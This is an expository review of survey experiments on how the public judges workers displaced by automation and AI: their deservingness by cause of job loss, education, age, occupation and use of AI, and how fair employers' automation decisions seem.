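Respondents preferred the sick worker to the one whose job was automated, although neither was to blame, which suggests that fault is not the only thing that matters. The most obvious reason for the preference is need, since illness brings costs and may make any work impossible.

### When the whole plant goes

In the other Spanish experiment, respondents imagined a firm based in Spain that dismissed almost all its workers and moved production to another region of Spain, to Portugal or to China. The firm either hired new workers there or ran the new site entirely with robots, which made six versions. Respondents then rated three government responses after a reminder that all of them cost money.

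On average, 57 per cent favoured compensating the dismissed workers and 79 per cent favoured offering them training. Neither figure differed detectably between the versions. Fewer, 51 per cent on average, wanted the government to stop the company from making the change, and this figure did vary by version. It was 48 per cent when new Spanish workers took over the jobs, 55 per cent for Portuguese workers and 57 per cent for Chinese workers. Robots produced no detectable rise over Spanish workers, even when the robots were in China. The overall average implies about 49 per cent across the three robot versions, if the six groups were of equal size.

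Each version had about 517 readers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points on the difference between two versions. The experiment would probably have detected a ten-point effect of robots on support for compensation, but it could easily have missed a three-point effect.

The Spanish result is compatible with the American finding on fault, even though it made no difference here whether a machine or locals replaced the workers. The American story concerned one worker, so a reader could wonder what was wrong with that worker. The Spanish firm dismissed nearly everybody, which gave respondents no reason to suspect anyone in particular, so they had little to blame the workers for in any of the six versions.

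In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020, *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*) recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed 5,685 of them. Most read a mock newspaper article about a garment plant with nine hundred jobs at risk. Depending on the version, a company spokesman blamed automation, falling demand, management mistakes, or outsourcing to France or to Cambodia. (One of the Cambodian versions also mentioned labour abuses.) A control group read about the same plant's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

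In the control group, 70 per cent chose financial assistance. Stories that blamed automation, falling demand or bad management pushed this up by three to seven points, but only the rise for bad management was clearly larger than chance, and the one for automation was borderline. The choice of import restrictions moved much more:

| Cause in the article | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No job losses (control) | 9% |
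| Automation | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% |

Even compared with a story in which nobody loses a job, a story in which a machine takes the job barely increased support for helping workers with money. Two features of the survey make this less striking. Seven in ten people had already chosen assistance, which left little room for a rise. People could also choose only one response, so anyone who moved to import restrictions had to leave another option. That is probably why support for assistance fell after the outsourcing stories, since readers are unlikely to have cared less about those workers.

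The list also had no option to prevent automation. After reading about automation, 5 points more people chose a tariff, although a tariff on foreign garments does nothing for a seamstress whose own employer has automated her job. The rise came from respondents who had not firmly backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. The share went from 7 to 8 per cent among her supporters and from 17 to 25 per cent among Donald Trump's. Some of these people may have wanted to prevent automation and chose a tariff as the closest option.

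For *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (2025), Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc surveyed 3,500 Americans between December 2021 and January 2022. They told each person that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees and gave one of three reasons. The company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Agreement that political leaders should prevent such layoffs was 9 percentage points higher when the reason was technology than when it was bankruptcy, and 14 points higher when the company was moving production abroad. Moving abroad also made people somewhat more supportive of leaders who would use force or ignore the rules, but technology did not.

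This looks like the opposite of the Spanish result, where robots added nothing to the demand for prevention, but the different comparison cases probably account for much of the difference. The American survey compared automation with bankruptcy, which leaves no jobs for a politician to protect. The Spanish survey compared robots with a firm that moved to another region and hired new staff there. Like automation, that move was the firm's choice. The American question also did not mention cost. Neither survey asked about deservingness at this point, and a person can think that the government should not stop a firm from automating and still think that the people it dismisses deserve two years of support.

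### The same question in eight countries

Balduini, Burgoon and colleagues compared technology with globalisation on a much larger scale in *Secular Economic Challenges and Public Support for Policy Interventions*, a study for INAPP, Italy's public institute for policy analysis. In the second half of 2020 they surveyed 20,000 people, 2,500 each in Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between packages of policies, not between workers. Each person chose once after an introduction about automation, which mentioned robotics and artificial intelligence, and once after an introduction about trade, foreign investment and global production chains.

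The answers were almost identical for automation and globalisation. Preferences did not differ significantly on any of the seven features of a package, such as its size, how the government would pay for it and who would get the money. People did distinguish between packages, since funding one through government debt cut support by about 10 points, but they didn't seem to mind which threat a package was meant to address.

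One feature of the packages comes close to testing deservingness. Some gave regular payments to workers who had lost their jobs to automation (or to globalisation), and others gave them to all citizens. Overall, respondents showed no significant preference between the two, but the American and British samples preferred payments to everyone, while the other six samples tended to dislike the idea.

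Balduini and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might have missed a real difference. The two introductions may have been too similar to make people think about separate problems, and opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average. Inattention may also have hidden a difference, since only 11,014 of the 20,000 respondents passed a check at the end of the survey. Dropping the others didn't change which policy features people liked, because anyone who looked at the packages could compare them. But the cause of the job losses appeared mainly in one introductory paragraph, which hurried respondents were likely to skip.

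### What each study compared technology with

| Study | Country | Technology compared with | Difference technology made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish survey, choice of worker | Spain | Low productivity | Chosen about 20 points more often |
| Spanish survey, choice of worker | Spain | Offshoring, foreign competition, bad management | None detected |
| Werfel and colleagues | US | Replacement by a domestic worker | Less fault |
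| Spanish survey, moving plant | Spain | New workers in another Spanish region | None detected |
| Di Tella and Rodrik | US | No job losses | Borderline rise in assistance, 5 points more for import restrictions |
| Baccini and colleagues | US | Bankruptcy | 9 points more for prevention |
| Balduini and colleagues | Eight countries | Globalisation | None detected |

People see workers displaced by technology as much more deserving of help than workers dismissed for low productivity, somewhat more deserving than workers replaced by a local, and about as deserving as workers who lost their jobs to offshoring or bad management. People would answer this way if they mainly asked whether the worker could have prevented the loss. Low productivity suggests that the worker could have, replacement by a local suggests it more weakly, and the other causes suggest that the worker couldn't have. On this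 reading, people distinguish only between losses that workers cause and losses that they don't, and they put automation in the second group, along with a boss's mistakes. Suppose Ruth's cousin does the same job at a rival firm and loses it because the owner signed a ruinous lease. The evidence suggests that people would be about as willing to help the cousin as to help Ruth.

This is still an inference from several surveys that measured different things. Only Werfel and colleagues asked directly about fault, and the other studies are consistent with the inference but don't test it. The preference for sick workers shows that people still distinguish among those who are blameless. All of these surveys could also have missed a small difference between technology and offshoring.

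All of these surveys also predate ChatGPT. The fieldwork in Spain, in the eight countries and for both American studies of whole plants took place between 2018 and January 2022, and the study by Werfel and colleagues came out in April 2022. Respondents who read about "new technology replacing human workers" in 2021 probably pictured a factory, whereas people reading the same words in 2026 may picture an office, possibly the one where they work.

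### Putting AI in the story

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, comes closer to this question with a conjoint experiment on 6,000 people. According to Northeastern University, where Beatrice Magistro works, the researchers randomly showed Americans and Canadians scenarios involving either the adoption of AI or offshoring and asked them to evaluate possible policies. Retraining was by far the most popular response to AI-related job loss, across party lines. This finding concerns what people want governments to do, and it doesn't settle whether they think a worker replaced by AI is less at fault, or deserves more, than one replaced by a robot or a colleague. McGill University reports that the researchers who compared automation with bankruptcy plan to study how voters react to job losses as new AI technologies emerge.

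An experiment to answer this question would need to compare more than two causes of job loss. If it compared only AI and offshoring and found no difference, people might treat all blameless losses alike, or their feelings about machines and foreigners might happen to be equally strong. Adding an older technology, such as ordinary scheduling software, would show whether people judge workers differently when the technology that displaced them is AI. Adding bad management and replacement by a local worker would link the results to the earlier studies. The worker's occupation, pay and age would have to be the same in every version.

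The study would also have to vary what readers know about the worker's performance. In half of the stories, she would have good reviews every year, and the other half would not mention her performance. If there is only the one line, good reviews should make a worker who lost her job to a local seem more deserving, but do little for a worker who lost her job to AI, because readers would not have suspected her of performing badly.

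The earlier stories involved no visible choice about whom to keep, because the garment plant closed and the Spanish firm dismissed almost everyone. AI often shrinks a team without abolishing it. Ruth's employer kept two of nine schedulers, and a neighbour may well ask why she wasn't one of them. The AI system explains why seven people had to go, but not why Ruth was chosen. So we should expect people to blame a worker less when AI replaces a whole department than when it replaces most of it, even though the worker's experience is the same. If the two remaining schedulers do all the work with the AI system's help, the story is even closer to the one in which a domestic worker takes over, and the advantage of having lost to a machine could disappear.

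Respondents would answer separate questions about how far the worker was at fault, who else was to blame, who should help her and how much she should receive each month. Five causes, each with and without the good reviews, make ten versions. With 500 respondents per version, the margin of error is about 0.12 standard deviations for a difference between two versions, but about 0.17 for the test of the prediction about good reviews, which compares one difference with another. Reducing the latter to 0.12 would take 1,000 respondents per version, or 10,000 people. That is half as many as Balduini and colleagues surveyed, and it doesn't include a version in which AI replaces only part of the team.

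## Which displaced workers are judged more deserving

If AI replaces both a 55-year-old clerk without a degree and a 25-year-old graduate analyst, people may want to help one more than the other, even though the experiments on causes give little reason to think they would blame either. This comparison seldom came up with earlier automation, which mostly replaced people without degrees. AI also does graduate office work, and graduates are already a large share of the unemployed, mainly because many more people now go to university. Diessner and colleagues, who ran the most direct experiment on education and deservingness, cite American data in which people with a four-year degree made up nearly 37 per cent of the unemployed at the start of 2026, the highest share on record.

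### Two laid-off workers on the same pay

Diessner and colleagues surveyed Americans online in October 2024 and analysed 3,916 responses, after dropping 62 that were completed in under three minutes. Each respondent compared six pairs of hypothetical workers who had recently been laid off from full-time jobs paying about $60,000 a year, roughly the American median. Had pay not been equal, people might have assumed that graduates had earned more. The workers varied at random in age (25, 40 or 55), sex, education (a college degree or none) and parents' class (lower, middle or upper). For each pair, respondents chose which worker should receive more income assistance from the government, then rated their support for such help for each worker from 0 to 10.

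A degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, so when only one of the two workers had a degree, the other was chosen about 60 per cent of the time. Men and younger workers were also less likely to be chosen, as they were when Spaniards chose between unemployed people.

Having a degree lowered a worker's rating by only a quarter of a point out of 10. This is a small effect, about 0.1 standard deviations, because the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A degree often affects which worker people put first, but it has little effect on how much they want to help either one.

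Parents' class mattered far more than a degree. Respondents chose a worker with upper-class parents about 20 percentage points less often than one with middle-class parents, and about 40 percentage points less often than one with lower-class parents. The rating gap between workers with upper-class and lower-class parents was 1.45 points, almost six times the effect of a degree. Neither control nor past pay explains the gap, because nobody chooses their parents and these workers had all earned the same. Respondents probably assumed that rich parents would help. "Upper class" is also a more direct sign than a degree that the worker has money to fall back on.

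The class effect may also have made the degree look less important than it is. The three classes appeared equally often, so the two workers' parents differed in class in two-thirds of pairs, and respondents probably chose by class in many of those. Real layoffs involve far fewer children of the upper class. If the researchers had left parents out, a degree might have lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by more than 10 points.

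### Why a degree counts against a worker

The researchers started with two opposite predictions. Graduates should look less deserving by the need criterion because they will find another job sooner. Workers without degrees should look less deserving by the control criterion because they could have gone to college and didn't. The second prediction seemed plausible in the United States, where politicians have promoted college as the way up since the Clinton years.

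The results favour need as the explanation for the degree penalty. After making their choices, respondents rated how far they agreed that graduates find new jobs much more easily, and the average answer was 6.5 out of 10. The degree penalty was more than twice as large among people above that average as among those below it. If the two groups were about equal in size, the penalty was over 13 points in the first and under 7 in the second. Respondents who strongly agreed that graduates had invested much more in the skills employers want penalised a degree slightly less than others did, but they still preferred to help the worker without one.

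Group loyalty doesn't explain why respondents judged displaced graduates less deserving than displaced workers without degrees. Respondents with degrees made the same judgment, though by a smaller margin than others did. The gap was larger among Democrats than among Republicans.

The survey asked about beliefs after the choices, which weakens the comparison by belief. To seem consistent, someone who has just passed over several graduates may agree that graduates recover well from losing a job. People who hold that belief also differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

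A second experiment in the survey avoids part of this problem. Before choosing, a random half of the respondents read that computers, smartphones and email had greatly improved the prospects of college-educated workers and considerably worsened those of everyone else. The degree penalty was 2.6 points larger in this half. With about 2,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 2 points, so the effect only slightly exceeds what chance could plausibly produce.

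Diessner and colleagues take this as further evidence for need, but their measurements also allow another explanation. The text raised agreement that the new technology had mostly benefited graduates by 0.55 points out of 10, but raised agreement that graduates find new jobs more easily by only 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Readers may therefore have penalised graduates for having already benefited from the technology, rather than because they expected them to find work quickly. If so, past gains would count against graduates even when they can't find work, whereas a penalty based on need would fade as soon as people saw them struggling.

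### What the study leaves out about AI

The researchers deliberately left AI out of the text because they thought the technology was at too early a stage, economists disagreed about who would win and lose from it, and the outcome would depend on choices by firms and governments. They also thought that beliefs about winners and losers change slowly. They suggest that if AI comes to do the work of highly skilled people, the public may over time become more willing to support graduates.

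The penalty would probably shrink before it disappeared. People who doubted that graduates find work easily still ranked graduates second, but by a smaller margin. If experience with AI led everyone to share that doubt, and if the belief that graduates find work easily causes the penalty, a gap of up to 7 points could remain.

Newer polls suggest that the public has reason to see educated workers both as benefiting from AI and as threatened by it. Semafor reports that in an American poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000. People who see the well-paid as AI's winners have the same reason as before to judge a displaced graduate less deserving. But in a British survey from April 2026, King's College London found that 19 per cent of graduate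 workers were very worried about AI replacing their own job, although most workers were not worried. Graduates who fear for their own jobs may find it easier to imagine that a laid-off analyst needs help.

### The clerk and the analyst

The clerk and the analyst differ in age and education, but suppose both are women who earned $60,000 and come from similar families. On the 0-to-10 scale, being 55 instead of 25 added 0.49 points and having no degree added 0.25, so the clerk should be rated 0.74 points higher than the analyst. But if the clerk's parents were upper class and the analyst's were lower class, the clerk would lose 1.45 points and end up 0.71 behind.

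Each of these numbers is an average. The 0.25 for a degree averages workers of 25, 40 and 55, and nothing guarantees that a degree costs each of them the same. If employers avoid hiring people in their late fifties, a degree may do little to reassure respondents about a 55-year-old. Here are two invented sets of ratings, both of which fit the published averages:

| Worker | Degree costs the same at every age | Degree costs less with age |
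|---|---|---|
| 25, degree (the analyst) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 25, no degree | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| 55, degree | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| 55, no degree (the clerk) | 5.74 | 5.74 |

(The starting value of 5 is arbitrary, and a degree costs a 40-year-old 0.25 in both columns.)

The clerk rates 0.74 higher than the analyst in both columns because the two differ in both age and education, so the errors from adding the averages cancel. But suppose the clerk has a colleague who is also 55 and has a degree. Going by the average, she should rate 0.25 below the clerk. In the second column she rates the same, because a degree doesn't lower a 55-year-old's rating, while it lowers a 25-year-old's by 0.50, twice the average. So the published estimates support a comparison of the clerk and the analyst, but they don't show how much a degree would have lowered the clerk's rating.

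*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) first tested whether the effect of one feature of AI rules depended on the others, and found no significant sign that it did. It then added up the effects of three features to predict how often people would choose each of eight complete packages of rules.

Adding effects together becomes inaccurate sooner for choices than for ratings. If respondents choose between a worker without a degree whose parents are lower class and a graduate whose parents are upper class, adding the two effects to an even chance gives the first worker 50 + 10 + 40 = 100 per cent. Nobody would ever choose the graduate, even before age or sex is considered. The true figure must be lower, if only because some people answer carelessly. When the survey repeated its first pair as its sixth, with the two workers in reverse order, some respondents picked a different worker. When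 the researchers dropped those people, the degree penalty grew slightly.

The example also uses two job titles, "clerk" and "analyst", that respondents did not see. Diessner and colleagues varied education but not occupation, and they didn't give a reason for the layoffs. Respondents might think an analyst has better prospects than someone described only as having a degree, or they might think AI now does that kind of work.

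### Programmers, artists and call-centre staff

Recent surveys that mention particular occupations mostly ask which jobs AI will or should take. They rarely ask whether the people who held those jobs deserve help, so the evidence on sympathy by occupation is indirect.

In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 73 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs for cashiers over the next 20 years, 67 per cent for factory workers, 59 per cent for journalists and 48 per cent for software engineers. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a 2026 Justice Research Group survey of about 2,500 working-class American voters. Majorities expected AI to hurt drivers, retail and service workers, office staff, and writers, designers and other creative workers.

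Expecting an occupation to shrink can raise or lower sympathy for its workers. Someone who thinks cashiers' jobs are disappearing will believe a laid-off cashier who says she can't find another one, which makes her seem needier, but may also wonder why she didn't leave years ago. The public is split about evenly on whether software engineering jobs will shrink, so about half may assume that a laid-off programmer will soon be hired elsewhere. Programmers also tend to be well paid, which makes them seem less needy, so a programmer will probably attract less sympathy than a cashier. A programmer who had spent a year applying without success might attract much more, since the degree penalty depended so heavily on beliefs about finding work.

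Call-centre workers may be judged the most deserving, although this is inferred from the deservingness criteria rather than from a survey about them. Respondents usually regard the work as modestly paid, and most won't assume it needs a degree. AI is also well suited to the work. *Working with AI* (2025), which scores occupations by how far generative AI applies to their tasks, ranks customer service representatives (about 2.9 million people in the United States) and telemarketers close to writers and not far below translators.

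Artists raise a different issue, because some people object to machines doing the work at all. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School distinguish resistance based on AI's performance, which fades as the technology improves, from resistance based on principle, which persists however good the technology gets. According to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a sample matched to the American census. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of occupations as things stand, and for 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than people. They still did not accept it for the other 42 per cent, nearly 400 occupations.

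Each occupation got only about 25 ratings on average, so any single occupation's position is uncertain. More importantly, wanting people to keep a job is different from wanting to help those who lose it. A parent may insist on a human nanny for the child's sake and give no thought to the nanny's income. Twenty-eight per cent of the American workers in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, and one said that they would never use it to replace artists. That worker was refusing to take part in the replacement, but could hold any view about what the state owes illustrators who lose their clients.

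### Junior staff

In experiments, young workers are judged least deserving. In the American ratings, compared with a 25-year-old, a 40-year-old scored 0.32 points higher and a 55-year-old scored 0.49 points higher, so most of the difference between 25 and 55 appears by age 40.

Polls show considerable worry about young workers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026. Fifty-six per cent thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a prediction that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made in 2025. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about AI's effect on their children's careers, and only 15 per cent were excited.

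These results are compatible because people have to rank young against old when they choose between two workers, but not when they answer a poll about entry-level jobs. A mother can worry about her son's prospects and still think that a 55-year-old with a mortgage should come first, perhaps partly because her son can move back home and the 55-year-old probably can't. So a programme for young people might be popular on its own but have less support than one for older workers if the two had to share a budget.

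Respondents might judge a graduate who has never been hired more harshly than one who was laid off, because she has not yet contributed anything. Or they might judge her more kindly, because she never had the chance to contribute.

### The charge that workers should have adapted

Some people will say that displaced workers had years of warning and should have learned to use AI or moved to another line of work. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* describes a Gallup survey that seems to support them. In the survey, 62 per cent of laid-off American workers had used AI once a year or less. Among tech workers, infrequent users were three times as likely to lose their jobs as regular users.

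These figures are correlations, and the first is a weak one. Many people who never use AI work in warehouses, shops or kitchens, where it has few uses and employers lay people off for other reasons. The comparison within tech is better because the jobs are more alike, but infrequent users may still have been concentrated in teams that their firms were going to cut anyway. Not using AI regularly was also common. *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* (Frueh, 2025) cites an American Psychological Association survey from spring 2025 in which nearly 47 per cent of workers used AI tools for work at least once a month.

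Even if using AI would have saved a worker's job, it is fair to blame her only if she could have foreseen the threat. An experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026) suggests that many people can't. Participants designed games that competed in a market against games made entirely by AI. They expected their own games to sell better, but the AI's games outsold them, and they revised their view only after seeing the AI at work. According to the paper, people who don't expect to be replaced have little reason to retrain. People who judge a worker after she is laid off may forget that she didn't know it would happen.

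People who see the threat often don't act on it. In the King's College survey, only 31 per cent of British parents with children aged 11 to 29 had talked with a child about AI and careers, and 29 per cent had encouraged a child towards a career that AI seemed less likely to affect. If most parents haven't raised the subject, it seems harsh to blame a 23-year-old for choosing the wrong degree at 18.

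The worker also needs a way to adapt. In a late 2025 survey by Jobs for the Future, an American nonprofit, only about a third of workers said their employer gave them the guidance they needed to use AI (TechIntelPro, *JFF 2026 Survey*, 2026). Public programmes do little to fill the gap. The Harvard researcher Rachel Lipson, quoted by Frueh, said the United States spends about 0.1 per cent of its GDP on helping people into work, second to last among OECD countries. Margaret Beier, a psychologist at Rice University, said older people can learn as well as younger ones on self-directed courses but often need more time and effort, so a 55-year-old clerk who is "slow to adapt" may be trying harder than the analyst.

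*In an AI World, Retraining Will Come from Employers, Not Higher Ed* (Campus Technology, 2018) reports a survey of employed Americans in which 61 per cent expected employers to pay for retraining, half looked to the federal government and 27 per cent said that workers themselves would pay. People who think employers should provide training can't easily fault a worker whose employer never offered any.

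Ruth, the 52-year-old scheduler, is a harder case because her employer offered a course and she turned it down. People can reasonably judge her less deserving than a colleague who took it, and they can add that fewer people will train if help is equally generous either way. But her firm needed only two of its nine schedulers, so seven would have lost their jobs even if all nine had taken the course. Ruth may be partly at fault for being among the seven, but the seven as a group did not lose their jobs by failing to train.

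It is unclear how many people accept the charge. In the closest experimental evidence, the American finding on degrees, the idea that workers without a degree had failed to invest in their skills hardly reduced the preference for helping them. But those workers made their decision about college decades ago, and respondents may judge a worker more harshly for refusing a free course in 2024. Lipson thinks sympathy may grow because AI threatens a wider range of jobs than earlier technology did, and more people will realise they could lose theirs.

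### The penalty for adapting

Workers who do use AI face a different kind of disapproval. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently chose to pay less to workers who had used AI. The penalty appeared for both hypothetical payments and real payments to gig workers, and it held across different tasks, types of worker and levels of perceived work quality.

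An early version of the paper explained the pay cut for workers who used AI by participants' belief that they deserved less credit. The 2026 version explains it by the beliefs that these workers made less effort and were less often the source of the main idea. Workers who did the core creative part of the task themselves recovered most of the lost pay, and contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty.

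Other experiments also found that people penalize those who rely on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 others by how well they expected them to do on a second job, and earned more if their rankings were accurate. They could see how accurate each person had been on the first job and how much that person had relied on AI, and they ranked people lower for relying on it more, even though they had been through the same kind of judgment themselves. They may have been judging ability rather than morals, since a worker who copies the AI's answers may know less. Disapproval seems a more likely motive in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), where participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model to complete a task.

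All of these experiments are about people who are working, and Kim and colleagues' are about how much those people should be paid. Someone deciding about unemployment benefit isn't paying for the claimant's work, and may not care whether she used AI to do it. But perceived effort also matters a lot in judgments about welfare, so disapproval of AI use could carry over. Suppose two copywriters lose their jobs when their agency gives all its writing to an AI system. One had used AI for two years, and the other had refused to use it. People who think workers should adapt will favour the first, and people who think using AI is a way of avoiding effort will favour the second. If both views are common, the average judgment could show little difference between the two copywriters.

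## Whether the employer is thought to act fairly

People's willingness to help Ruth, the laid-off scheduler, need not depend on whether they condemn her employer. One neighbour may want Ruth to have two years of benefits and still think any sensible manager would have bought the system. Another may call the firm heartless but think Ruth can manage without help because she has a paid-off house.

Fairness also differs from blame. A shop owner who closes her shop to retire is entirely responsible for her assistant's job loss, but few people would say she wronged him.

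### The same layoff with and without machines

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, measured both judgments in one experiment. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a short news-style article about a food manufacturer that planned to lay off a fifth of its workforce of more than 100,000. In every version, an employee of fifteen years complained that the company had communicated badly, and the article warned that many workers would end up unemployed or in lower-paid jobs. In the control version, a spokesperson called the cuts a step towards restructuring and gave no details. In the machine version, the spokesperson added that new technology allowed more efficient production and that the company would automate part of its work. (A third group read the machine version after learning that the US government ranks among the most effective in the world.)

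Naming machines did not change how much people wanted to help. Support for retraining and financial assistance was 0.0016 standard deviations higher than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the experiment rules out all but a very small effect. Support for taxing or regulating firms, which Ladreit treats as a way of punishing them, was 0.03 higher, also too small a difference to detect. The two groups also gave almost identical answers when asked how fair it was for these workers to lose their jobs.

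Respondents' view of firms did change. They chose between saying that businesses are justified in replacing people with robots and computers if they get better work at lower cost, and saying that there should be limits on such replacement even then. In the control group, 35.7 per cent chose "justified", and the machine version raised this share by 4.2 points. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the true rise could be between almost nothing and 8 points.

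Ladreit concludes that people don't see automation as particularly unfair to workers and think firms are justified in automating. Her data fit the first claim better than the second, because about 60 per cent of people who had read about the machines still chose limits. The machine version also gave a reason for the layoffs and the control version didn't, so hearing any explanation may have made readers more forgiving.

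She also asked who should be responsible for dealing with the harm to workers. In the control group, 84 per cent said that firms probably or definitely should be, compared with over 70 per cent for the government, 64 per cent for the workers themselves and 56 per cent for charities and other civil society groups. Since 35.7 per cent of the group thought firms were justified in replacing people with machines, at least 19 per cent must have thought this while also holding firms responsible for the harm, though the two views sound opposed. Similarly, at least 48 per cent held both firms and workers responsible.

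Naming machines as the cause of job loss barely changed how much responsibility respondents assigned to firms (0.003 standard deviations). Ladreit suggests that it was already too high to rise much. That can only be part of the explanation, because respondents could still have moved from "probably" to "definitely".

Some people may be angry at firms even though the averages don't show it. Among people without a college degree, the machine version raised support for taxing firms by 0.16 standard deviations, while among graduates it lowered support slightly. But Ladreit compared many subgroups on many policies, and a few such differences would turn up by chance.

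### What makes automation seem fairer

Ladreit's readers learned that automation was efficient, but not who would benefit. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, filled that gap. In March 2022 they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a manufacturer that was introducing a new computer-based technology. Respondents fell at random into three groups:

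- The costs-only group read a news-style story in which an employee of twenty years called the change devastating and said that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay.
- The vague group read that production costs would fall, that prices could fall too, and that some jobs would be gained and others lost.
- The numbers group saw four tables, each with randomly chosen figures for prices, jobs and wages before and after the change.

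Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the company's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 in the costs-only group, 3.37 in the numbers group and 3.68 in the vague group. The vague and costs-only groups differed by about half a standard deviation, which is large for a few sentences of text.

Magistro and her co-authors think that people who read only that there would be gains and losses imagined bigger gains than the tables showed. On average, the tables showed 67 new high-skilled jobs and 100 lost low-skilled ones. But only the costs-only story included a distressed worker, so some of the gap may come from his absence in the other two groups and not from the benefits.

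The tables give cleaner evidence because only the numbers changed. Here are the average fairness ratings, with the pay figures that Americans and Canadians saw:

| Feature | Less favourable outcome | More favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | Unchanged: 3.19 | Halved: 3.52 |
| High-skilled jobs (200 before) | 200 after: 3.32 | 350 after: 3.43 |
| Low-skilled jobs (200 before) | 50 after: 3.34 | 150 after: 3.43 |
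| Low-skilled pay ($30,000 before) | $20,000 after: 3.35 | $25,000 after: 3.42 |
| High-skilled pay ($100,000 before) | $125,000 after: 3.39 | $150,000 after: 3.38 |

Price mattered most. A price cut of 20 per cent raised the rating to 3.44, an effect about three times as large as that of sparing 100 low-skilled workers. Whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines made no difference. Magistro and colleagues also found that Americans responded only to prices, whereas people in the other three countries also responded to jobs and wages.

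People may care a great deal about the workers and still think the price cut matters more. If a car drops from $25,000 to $12,500 and the firm sells 10,000 a year (an invented figure), its customers save $125 million a year, or $1.25 million for each of the 100 workers. The result also depends on the ranges the researchers chose, and a price cut of 2 per cent might have mattered less than the jobs.

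While ratings of fairness moved by up to 0.45 points, support for policies stayed where it was. The researchers asked about eight, including retraining, basic income, job guarantees and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. None differed between the groups by more than 0.07 points on the same kind of five-point scale. So in both this study and Ladreit's, people changed their minds about the firm without changing their minds about what the government should do. (Opinions about policy may simply be more settled than opinions about a company they have just read about.)

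### Does efficiency excuse the firm?

One explanation for these results is that people may dislike the layoffs but forgive a firm that replaces workers with something better or cheaper. They may think that the firm had no choice because its rivals were automating too, that everyone benefits through lower prices, or that an owner is entitled to run a business as cheaply as possible. The last two reasons give different predictions for a firm that automates, keeps its prices the same and earns more profit. People should still forgive this firm if they think owners are entitled to cut costs, but not if they forgive firms because prices fall.

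The tables allow something close to a test of this. Everyone in the numbers group read that production costs would fall, so when the price stayed the same, the firm kept at least part of the savings. Fairness then averaged 3.19, almost the same as for the costs-only story. With an unchanged price, no new high-skilled jobs and the largest loss of low-skilled jobs, it fell to 3.09. With the price halved, 150 new high-skilled jobs and the smaller loss of low-skilled jobs, it was 3.60.

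People gave the firm less credit when customers gained nothing, but they didn't condemn it overall, since the average of 3.09 was still just above the midpoint of the scale. That average could come from many indifferent respondents, or from equal numbers who approve and disapprove. The tables also didn't include profits, and some respondents may have assumed that the savings paid for the new technology.

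People were also somewhat more willing to automate than to call automation fair. Magistro and colleagues asked respondents whether they would make the same decision if they were chief executive. In the costs-only group, the average answer was 3.42, compared with 3.23 for fairness. Some people apparently think a manager has to do things that aren't quite fair.

Older research suggests that people will probably consider an employer's profits when judging its fairness. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a firm that cut wages by 5 per cent when it could easily have hired replacements at the lower wage. If the firm was making money, 77 per cent called the cut unfair. If it was losing money, 68 per cent called the cut acceptable.

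*When are Layoffs Acceptable?* (Charness and Levine, 2000) extended this work to layoffs. Charness and Levine telephoned people in Vancouver and Toronto in 1997 and in Silicon Valley in 1997 and 1998, and got about 125 answers for each scenario. People rated layoffs from 0 (very unfair) to 3 (completely fair). Charness and Levine expected layoffs due to new technology to seem less fair than layoffs due to falling demand, because a firm with better technology can afford to keep people, while a firm facing falling demand is fighting for survival. But the ratings were too close to tell apart. Layoffs due to new technology scored 1.57 in Canada and 1.71 in Silicon Valley, and those due to falling demand scored 1.71 and 1.58.

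This seems to show that people excuse automation even when the firm could afford to keep its workers. However, Charness and Levine point out that respondents may have assumed the whole industry had the new technology, so that the firm needed it to stay in business. If so, they excused the firm because they thought it had no choice, and they might be less sympathetic to a firm that could have survived without automating.

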